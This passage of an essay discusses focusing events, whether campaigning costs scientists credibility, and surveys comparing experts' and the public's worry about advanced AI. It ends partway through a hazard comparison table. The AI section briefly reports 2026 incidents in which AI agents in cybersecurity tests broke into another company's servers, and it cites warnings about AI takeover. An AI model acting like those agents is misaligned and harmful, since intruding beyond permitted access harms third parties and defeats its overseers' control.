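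Congress passed 11 laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020, including a relief package of about $2 trillion. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws paid for tests, treatment and economic support but did almost nothing to prevent another pandemic. The researchers expected broader reform after the emergency. In December 2022 Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, a modest step compared with the relief spending.

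Policy can also change before anyone has worked out what went wrong. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded police and surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks began work more than a year after they happened. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, notes that conservatives had wanted many of the act's provisions for years. The attacks gave supporters a chance to pass these provisions, whether or not they addressed the weaknesses the hijackers had used.

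### Whether a disaster is needed

Several governments have acted on a hazard without waiting for a disaster. The United States banned most CFC aerosols seven years before British scientists reported the ozone hole. The European Union banned farmers from using antibiotics to speed up animals' growth, though no dramatic outbreak had prompted the ban. The H5N1 scare of 2005 led Congress to change the law on vaccine makers' liability and fund preparations for a pandemic that did not come. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that when cases build up slowly, governments can use the time to prepare.

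Reform can also begin before the event that later gets the credit. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whom Birkland cites, showed that Congress and regulators had turned from promoting nuclear power to controlling it by 1974. That was five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people believe ended the industry's growth in the United States.

The effect of the ozone hole is harder to judge. Governments had already agreed in March 1985 to keep negotiating on CFCs, so some kind of treaty was likely even without the hole's discovery, but they might have settled for a freeze or a smaller cut. Regulation can happen without a disaster, but a disaster may make it faster or stricter, and it is hard to measure by how much.

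An event can also make agreement harder. After the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School in Colorado, politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games, music, parents and a lack of school funding. Congress passed tougher penalties and more money for school security, which avoided most of the argument. Birkland suggests that when an event makes a problem clearer, people who benefit from existing policy may resist change more strongly, with American mass shootings as a possible example. COVID-19 likewise left Republicans and Democrats further apart in their trust in health agencies.

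People in different countries can react very differently to the same event. After a tsunami caused a nuclear accident at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, Germany decided within months to close all its reactors by the end of 2022, while Britain kept its plans to build new ones. The accident did not change the risk of a tsunami in either country. Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement and an earlier plan to close its reactors, so the accident strengthened a position many voters held.

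### Naming the event afterwards

The main objection to the theory is that it can be circular. If researchers call an event "focusing" only when attention or policy changes afterwards, every focusing event will seem to have caused change. Birkland accepts much of this criticism and calls his theory "entirely retrodictive", meaning that it explains events only after their effects are known. His definition of a potential focusing event partly solves the problem, because researchers can apply it before they know the outcome and then count how many such events led to change.

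Researchers disagree about what counts as a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 was not a classic focusing event because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) calls it a prime example.

Looking backwards from a reform creates a related problem. Birkland looks for effects in the two years after an event. Suppose that serious accidents in some industry happen at random, once every two years on average, and have no influence on Congress. The chance that at least one occurred in the two years before any given law is:

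1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63

A historian would therefore find a plausible trigger for nearly two thirds of the laws. Testimony and draft bills can show whether legislators were responding to the accident, as they were after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Credit is harder to assign when several events contribute, because people tend to remember the last one before the law passed.

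## Whether campaigning costs scientists their credibility

When no sudden event draws attention to a hazard, worried scientists can campaign for action themselves, but many don't. *How scientists can contribute to the social movements* cites an international survey in which 58 percent of scientists were willing to engage in climate advocacy but only 29 percent did, and many feared losing credibility. The evidence supports that fear much more for some kinds of campaigning, such as endorsing a presidential candidate, than for others, such as urging action on climate change.

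### Schneider's "double ethical bind"

In October 1989 *Discover* magazine published an interview with Stephen Schneider, one of the climate scientists who had revised the first estimates of nuclear winter. He said that he and his colleagues were bound as scientists to tell the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat, but also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which required public support and therefore media coverage. To get that coverage, he said, "we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and say little about any doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, he said, adding, "I hope that means being both."

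Critics often quoted Schneider's words about scary scenarios and left out the last sentence. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further in *APS News*, the newspaper of the American Physical Society, by quoting him as saying that scientists should consider "stretching the truth", words he had never used. Schneider replied in the same newspaper that he had been criticising a style of news that leaves no time for caveats. He recommended that scientists use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, write longer articles and books for people who want the details, and make clear which of their probabilities are subjective. He argued that what can happen and how likely it is are scientific questions, but that what to do about it is a choice about values.

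Even in the full interview, he treats leaving out doubts as necessary to get attention, so his critics did not invent the problem. His remedies also help readers more than television viewers, most of whom will never open the book. People dropped the caveat when they quoted him, which shows how hard the problem is.

In 2004 Chris Thomas and colleagues estimated that 15 to 37 percent of the species they studied would be "committed to extinction" by 2050, meaning that they would eventually die out. Many news reports said a million species would disappear by that date. *What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges* discusses the fear that such hyperbole amounts to "crying wolf", but points out that results full of caveats are unlikely to attract coverage.

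### Rowland and Hansen

Sherwood Rowland called for a ban on CFC aerosols within months of publishing the ozone theory in 1974, and he testified to Congress and state legislatures. An aerosol trade magazine speculated that he was working for Soviet intelligence. By several accounts, industry groups and many chemistry departments stopped inviting him to speak for about a decade. But the National Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 1978, and he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1995. *Advocacy*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes credibility with the public from credibility with colleagues. Rowland lost credibility mostly with colleagues, and he regained it once the evidence supported him.

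The NASA climate scientist James Hansen became a campaigner gradually. After testifying in 1988 that warming had begun, he mostly avoided the media for more than a decade. In 2006 he told the *New York Times* that NASA officials were trying to control his interviews, and the agency's inspector general later found that its press office had played down or misrepresented climate research. He later called for a tax on fossil fuels and for more nuclear power. In 2009 police arrested him at a protest against coal mining in West Virginia. The American Meteorological Society gave him its highest research award that year, though some members objected. He left NASA in 2013, partly to campaign and to support lawsuits against the government.

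Neither man's career shows that campaigning is safe for scientists, because both were established before they began and both were right about the main danger. A junior researcher who campaigned for a mistaken theory and lost their job would probably not appear in any history. Pollsters did not track how much the public trusted either man, so evidence about the effect on public trust has to come from experiments.

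### Recommending a policy

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment in 2014 and published it in 2017. One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that more than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The post had six versions, each with a different level of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. The mildest version reported a finding. Others described the dangers, discussed the options, urged action in general, or called for a particular policy.

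Readers found Wilson about equally credible when he reported a finding, urged action or called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal power plants. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants. None of the posts changed trust in climate scientists as a group. But the experiment could easily have missed a small cost. With about 200 people reading each post, the smallest difference between two posts that it had an 80 percent chance of detecting was roughly:

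2.8 × √(2 ÷ 200) = 0.28 standard deviations

Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to treat them as "a green light" to speak without thinking about the consequences, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

Other experiments also suggest that scientists' credibility depends more on what they recommend than on whether they recommend anything. *A little bit of activism increases trust in climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in the Netherlands in which 1,000 people were given either a neutral or a more activist text about planting greenery in gardens. The mild activism raised trust, but few people oppose planting greenery in gardens. In an American experiment, climate scientists gained credibility by proposing education campaigns in opinion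 articles, but not by proposing regulation.

How scientists live can also affect their credibility. In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published two large online surveys about a climate researcher who advised people to fly less and save energy at home. Participants who read that the researcher had a large carbon footprint found the researcher much less credible and were less willing to follow the advice, whether or not they thought climate change was important. In 2019 the same team found that researchers could regain most of the lost credibility by cutting their own emissions. A scientist who only reports measurements is probably less open to a charge of hypocrisy than one who tells people how to behave.

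### Protests and arrests

Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, ran two experiments in which Americans read about two environmental scientists and rated both. In the first, with 491 people, one scientist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other gave talks and interviews. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the activist's competence at 5.44 and the other scientist's at 5.65, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. They agreed with the two scientists about equally.

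The second experiment, with 636 people, compared a scientist whom police had arrested for trying to block a freight train with one who only taught and did research. Participants rated the credibility of the arrested scientist's findings at 6.71 out of 10, compared with 8.15 for the other's. Both ratings were well above the middle of the scale. Participants also trusted the arrested scientist's whole field slightly less.

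The descriptions may have exaggerated these differences. The non-activist in the first experiment claimed to speak "as a neutral expert", and the one in the second answered questions with "evidence-based information". Those phrases could have raised their ratings by themselves. Participants also saw an activist and a non-activist one after the other, which made the contrast more obvious than it would be in a newspaper.

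Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, used a different method and found no such loss of credibility. Each of their 2,856 American participants read one news report about a protest against offshore drilling. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed the protest or took part, and in others no scientist appeared. The results on trust in environmental scientists in general were about 38 times as likely if the scientist's role had no effect as if it had one. The evidence about trust in the scientist himself was much weaker, and came only from comparing endorsing the protest with joining it. Many participants may also have hardly noticed him, since only 29 percent of those who read about him mentioned a scientist when they summarised the report.

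The scientist's protest did not make participants oppose drilling more or give more money to environmental groups either. Thürmer and colleagues point out, however, that some activists aim to attract media attention or pressure politicians, and don't need public approval for that.

### *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden

In October 2020 *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans in summer 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. The main analysis covered the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump.

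Among Trump supporters, reading about *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden lowered trust in the journal as an informed source by 0.85 standard deviations. The share who asked to see its articles on COVID-19 vaccines also fell from 37 to 23 percent, so they were doing more than expressing annoyance in a survey. Biden supporters' trust rose by only 0.11 standard deviations. The endorsement barely changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

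In the table, a minus sign means less trust, and the numbers are in standard deviations.

| Kind of campaigning | Experiment | Effect on the scientist or journal | Effect on scientists generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urging action | Kotcher and colleagues | None found | None found |
| Recommending a policy | Kotcher and colleagues | Lower for nuclear power, not for coal limits | None found |
| Rallies and letters | Thürmer and colleagues | −0.15 (competence) | Not measured |
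| Endorsing or joining a protest | Dablander and colleagues | No loss from joining rather than endorsing | None found |
| Arrest at a blockade | Thürmer and colleagues | −0.54 (credibility of findings) | −0.25 (own field) |
| Endorsing a candidate | Zhang | −0.85 among Trump supporters, +0.11 among Biden supporters | −0.13 and −0.16 among Trump supporters, none found among Biden supporters |

Endorsing a candidate is the form of campaigning best documented to reduce a scientist's credibility. Civil disobedience probably reduces it too, at least for the scientist who gets arrested. Rallies seem to do little harm, and studies have found no measurable loss from calling for action in general. Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues (2026), in *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists*, reviewed research on climate campaigning and found no consistent gain or loss in credibility. The effects researchers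 did find were modest in either direction, according to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*.

### Averages, parties and countries

An average can hide a loss of trust in one party. In Zhang's experiment, 39.5 percent of the people analysed supported Trump. The average effect on whether people thought American scientists were well informed was therefore:

0.395 × (−0.130) + 0.605 × 0.049 ≈ −0.02

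That is close to zero, although Trump supporters' trust clearly fell. They already trusted scientists much less than Biden supporters did, so the endorsement somewhat widened an existing gap. Most scientists had no say in *Nature*'s decision, but Trump supporters trusted them less because of it.

In the experiment by Thürmer and colleagues, civil disobedience also damaged scientists' credibility less among left-leaning participants. But Dablander and colleagues found no sign that Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to a scientist's part in a protest. A party label may provoke a stronger partisan reaction than a cause does, even one that divides the parties.

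Political division over scientists is often weaker outside the United States. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey of 71,922 people. Average trust was 3.62 on a five-point scale, and no country's average was low. In most countries, political orientation was not clearly linked to trust. Only 23 percent of respondents disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies. A separate survey in the United States found that 67 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates.

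Approval of advocacy in principle doesn't show how people will react when a scientist recommends something they dislike. But the survey suggests that campaigning puts trust in scientists' honesty and openness at greater risk than trust in their competence. Seventy-eight percent of respondents thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but only 57 percent thought most of them were honest, and 42 percent thought they paid attention to other people's views.

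### Whether scientists say too little

Some researchers worry more about scientists' caution than about their campaigning. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and expect criticism if they exaggerate, so they may demand more evidence for an alarming result than for a reassuring one. One of their examples was sea level, which rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's best estimate in 2001 had been less than 2.

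In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but it left out any further acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because it could not yet calculate it. The panel said so openly, but many people missed the caveat and took 59 centimetres as the upper limit, which made the danger look smaller.

Other forecasts were too high, including Hansen's middle scenario from 1988. In 1990 the IPCC projected that without new controls, sea level would rise by about 6 millimetres a year and temperature by about 0.3°C a decade, but both rose more slowly. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007 and found no general tendency to overestimate or underestimate. Individual scientists have made larger errors than the panel. Peter Wadhams, a Cambridge specialist in sea ice, expected the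 Arctic to lose nearly all its summer ice by about 2015, but several million square kilometres remained.

Brysse and colleagues are therefore right about some important cases, but not about climate forecasts in general. It is also hard to tell whether scientists left out a danger because they feared sounding dramatic or because they didn't understand it well enough. The panel left out faster ice flow because nobody could model it well, just as ozone models left out reactions on polar clouds. Committees that include only what they can calculate will miss some dangers, even if their members are willing to sound alarming. Their caution could also damage trust if the harm turns out worse than they said, but nobody seems to have measured that loss of trust in the way Zhang measured the loss from an endorsement.

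### Alarms repeated over decades

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of a single text, so they can't show whether a loss of trust fades or builds up. Suppose each political episode lowered Trump supporters' belief that scientists are well informed by 0.13 standard deviations, and the loss was permanent. The existing gap between Trump and Biden supporters on that question was 0.756, so the number of episodes needed to produce a gap that size from nothing would be:

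0.756 ÷ 0.130 ≈ 6

If each loss of credibility faded before the next episode, no lasting gap would form. Trust in *Nature* fell only a third to a half as much among Trump supporters who had already assumed that the journal endorsed a candidate as among those who thought it very unlikely. Later episodes may therefore have less effect, or these people may have lowered their trust in the journal earlier.

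Real campaigns also provoke replies from opponents, which the experiments left out. Surveys just before and after the March for Science, a series of rallies in April 2017, found that liberals' attitudes to scientists improved while conservatives' attitudes worsened. The sociologist Gordon Gauchat found that between 1974 and 2010, the share of people with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community fell from nearly half to just over a third among American conservatives, but changed little among other Americans. Scientists campaigned on ozone and climate during those years, but conservative politics also changed a great deal, and nobody can separate the effects of the two.

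None of the experiments tested what happens when a warning turns out to be wrong. The closest evidence comes from tornado warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that, after allowing for other differences, tornadoes killed more Americans in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. But when JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, they found that residents' estimates of the local false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. A tornado warning proves right or wrong within about an hour, while a climate forecast can take decades, and by then few people may remember who made it.

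## Who is more worried about advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. That July, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same statement in a YouGov poll, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

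Because the experts who signed had chosen to do so, that poll doesn't show that the public agrees with experts in general. Surveys of AI researchers in general have found them much less worried than the public about most effects of AI. Some company staff and safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems under human control, are much more alarmed than other researchers. Whether experts or the public appear more alarmed therefore depends on which experts are included, and on whether the question is about worry, probability or policy.

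### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Later in 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at major AI conferences or in major journals. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and several colleagues published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey included several differently worded questions about existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

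Respondents divided 100 percent among five possible outcomes of building machines that outperform people at every task, and 38 percent of them gave at least 10 percent to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Another question asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. A third version asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, and about half the respondents put the probability at 10 percent or more.

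The answers to the third question should have been lower than those to the second, because AI could destroy humanity without humans losing control of it, for instance if someone used it to design a weapon. Different people answered the two versions, but AI Impacts had assigned them at random, so the most likely explanation is that respondents were giving rough impressions. The format of a question can matter even more. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction, people gave a median of 5 percent when asked for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, and about 1 in 15 million when asked for odds of "1 in X".

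About two thirds of the AI researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. A survey that asks only whether people are excited or concerned will not capture this combination of views.

### Comparing researchers with the public

The best-known comparison is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). It draws on surveys conducted from August to October 2024 of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts who had written papers for or presented at AI conferences. Fifty-one percent of the public were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of the experts. Seventy-six percent of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the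 public.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey by University College London (UCL), found a similar difference. The team invited nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers in mid-2024 and analysed 4,260 replies. Only 9 percent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the public in a 2023 British government survey.

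*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 people who work on AI and 212 who don't, mostly Europeans, in 2025. Some participants were recruited through university mailing lists and Reddit, so the survey is not a reliable measure of the gap's size, but the gap was in the same direction as in the other two studies. The table compares answers from all three.

| View | Experts | Public | Gap |
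|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (McClain and colleagues) | 15% | 51% | Ordinary |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs (McClain and colleagues) | 39% | 64% | Ordinary |
| Risks outweigh benefits (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 9% | 28% | Ordinary |
| AI's present effect on society is negative (Loakman and Lin) | 46% | 83% | Ordinary |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI (McClain and colleagues) | 70% | 66% | Little or none |
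| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI (McClain and colleagues) | 55% | 55% | None |
| Regulation will do too little, rather than too much (McClain and colleagues) | 56% | About 60% | Little or none |
| AI will reduce jobs for truck drivers (McClain and colleagues) | 62% | 33% | Reversed |

The experts were more relaxed than the public about some issues, but they were about as worried about false information and weak regulation, and more pessimistic about at least one occupation. In the Pew survey, 63 percent of male experts and 36 percent of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country.

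None of the questions in the table is about extinction. Philipp Brauner and colleagues came closer in early 2023, when they asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the German public to rate scenarios for the next ten years. Each person saw a random selection from a list of 71, which included machines destroying humanity. The public feared a total loss of human control, while the experts thought such outcomes highly unlikely, according to *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026). On existential risk itself, then, the gap was the ordinary one, with the public more worried than the experts. But an expert who gave extinction a 5 percent chance over a century could also have called it highly unlikely by 2033.

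### Why only 3 percent named existential risk

The UCL survey also asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk. More named malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) or the effect on jobs (7 percent).

This may be compatible with the mean estimate of 16 percent in the 2023 survey, because the UCL question made people choose among their worries. A researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of catastrophe may still worry more about false information, which is already spreading. Few people rank their worries by expected deaths, which would put even a 5 percent chance of extinction first.

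A mean can also be high when most people's estimates are low. Suppose 80 of 100 researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and the other 20 put it at 60 percent. The median is 5 percent, and the mean is:

0.80 × 5 + 0.20 × 60 = 16 percent

In this example, only 20 of the 100 think catastrophe is more likely than not. But if just 3 of them named it as their greatest worry, the other 17 would be worrying more about something else, which would be strange. One explanation is that the UCL team counted worries about "alignment and control", meaning whether AI will do what people want, as a separate category, which accounted for another 4 percent. Up to 7 percent of respondents may therefore have named something close to existential risk. The UCL sample also included social scientists and people who apply AI in other fields, who may think less about its long-term future.

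O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey because an organisation focused on existential risk ran it, and because asking for a single probability hides researchers' uncertainty. Both objections are reasonable, but their own question can't show how many researchers take extinction seriously without putting it first. Together, the two surveys suggest that many AI researchers see a small but real chance of catastrophe and usually worry more about other things.

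### The most worried experts

The highest estimates come mostly from people who run AI companies or specialise in safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 10 to 25 percent chance that something will go catastrophically wrong for civilisation, and that Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research, has given 20 percent. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these estimates would make little sense because they cover different outcomes, periods and conditions.

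Surveys of this group are small. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports a survey of 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk in 2021. Their median estimate was a 30 percent chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers another group, people who had made forecasts about AI progress in 2025 and mostly shared the concerns of safety researchers. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, about twice the share of AI researchers who had given at least 10 percent in 2023.

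Part of this difference probably comes from self-selection, since people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to go into safety research. The rest of the field can end up less worried because people who expect AI to end in disaster may not want to build it.

Company staff in general may be less worried than these estimates suggest. In the Pew survey, 39 percent of experts at private companies had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 60 percent of those at universities. The employees who warn the public are self-selected, and nobody seems to have surveyed a random sample of staff at the leading AI companies about extinction.

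### Expert surveys since 2025

Most of this evidence about researchers dates from 2023 and 2024, before the latest AI systems. The 2023 survey is still the usual reference for their estimates of extinction risk. For example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the same question in November and compared their answers with the researchers' answers from three years earlier.

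The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of specialists several times since the summer of 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was imminent. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of math problems.

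Later rounds asked the same questions of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). This is much better than comparing separate polls. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers AI's effect on society by 2040, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population. But the question about deaths leaves out an outcome that many safety researchers also fear, a permanent loss of human control in which few people die.

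Superforecasters were less worried than AI specialists in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. The specialists gave a median 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 0.38 percent.

### The incidents and warnings of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar cases with their own models, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), although people had disabled some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

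More warnings followed in September. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and earlier worked at OpenAI, said the people building AI thought it might wipe out humanity before the decade ended, according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Amodei said a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. In November, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported.

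Other experts objected to the tone of these warnings. New Vision describes a September event with members of the International Scientific Panel on AI, which advises the United Nations. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the panel, said "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio, who co-chairs it, wanted scientists to separate what they know about the risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate. He takes the danger seriously, given his own estimate of 20 percent, so the dispute was partly about how to talk about it.

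### What the polls showed

The incidents may be focusing events, since they were sudden and the news media covered them widely. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38 percent of Americans were very concerned, and another 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Earlier that month, about two thirds of Americans in a Politico poll saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The headline of Landymore's (2026) article on the same poll, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, is too strong, since a person can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

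CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted companies to slow AI development, not stop it.

Quinnipiac's question about everyday life shows much less sign of an effect. In April 2025, 44 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a rise to 55 percent by March 2026, four months before the break-in at Hugging Face. In September the figure was 53 percent. A 2-point fall is within the normal chance variation between two such polls, so opinion on this question had probably not changed.

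The two results are compatible. An attack on one company's computers gives people little reason to change their minds about AI in schools or at work, but it might make them think AI could escape human control. However, a single reading of 73 percent can't show how much of the concern about survival was new, and 70 percent of voters had already agreed with the extinction statement in 2023.

Other polls show rising concern but don't show that a particular event caused it. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to nearly 40 percent in 2026, after two years of improving attitudes. That poll, by Bentley University and Gallup, let people answer that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, which helps explain why its figures are lower than Quinnipiac's. In Rutgers University's *Americans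 Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026.

Much of the change may have been among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity, compared with 61 and 44 percent in 2026. Events that everyone could read about can't fully explain this, unless liberals and conservatives interpreted them differently. Party politics may also have mattered. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans in the Rutgers poll were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's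 *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

### Concern, probability and salience

People who say they are concerned about human survival may not think extinction is likely, since someone can reasonably be "very concerned" about a 1 percent chance of it. Amodei and Irving gave probabilities, so their figures can't be compared directly with Quinnipiac's 73 percent. Safety researchers probably give higher probabilities than most of the public, which would be a reversed gap, but no survey has yet established this by asking both groups the same question about existential risk.

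Public estimates of the probability may not be very firm. Kestin and Soares polled people at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, spent an hour presenting his case and answering questions. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of existential risk if AI development went largely unimpeded rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. Many of those who had heard little about the subject changed their answers, and their estimates rose by 12 points on average. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. People who attend such a talk are not typical of the public, and many may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

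The gap is most clearly reversed in how much the risk is on people's minds. Safety researchers spend their careers on existential risk, and some have left their jobs to warn about it. Most polls of the public don't measure how much people think about it, but Jamie Elsey and David Moss of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, came close in April 2023. About seven in ten Americans they surveyed said they worried about AI little or not at all in daily life. When asked which of five threats was most likely to cause human extinction, 4 percent chose AI and 42 percent chose nuclear war. Those answers came before the extinction statement and the incidents of 2026, so AI may well be on people's minds more now.

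The public and AI researchers in general have more similar priorities. In September 2026, 52 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents acting on their own, while 33 percent said the opposite. The researchers in the UCL survey also named malicious use more often than loss of control.

### Support for regulation

Experts and the public show little sign of disagreeing on whether governments should do more. In 2024 most experts and most of the public worried that regulation would be too weak, and the employees who signed the July 2026 letter also wanted government action. In September, 86 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate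 its safety.

Democrats and Republicans also differ less in their support for regulation than in how much they worry. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll in which 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. But about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

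Most people doubt that the government will manage AI well. In a May poll, CBS News (2026) found that 67 percent of Americans thought the government probably or certainly would not ensure that AI was used appropriately. Experts were only slightly more hopeful in 2024, when 53 percent of them and 62 percent of the public told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

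## Does AI risk look more like climate change or nuclear power?

People who fear advanced AI often compare it to climate change, because specialists recognised that danger before most of the public did. Doubters are more likely to compare it to technologies such as nuclear power, which frightened the public more than the specialists. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has likened AI to the birth of nuclear weapons and said it "might end up being more urgent" than climate change (Daniel, 2023, *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*).

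### Nine features of eight hazards

The table compares the hazards as they stood when warnings about them became prominent. The entries are rough judgements, and a question mark means informed people dispute the entry.

| Feature | Ozone loss | Climate change | Radon | Pandemics | Antibiotic resistance | Nuclear power | Chemical waste | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | Medium | Medium? | Low | High once one starts | Low | High | High | High? |
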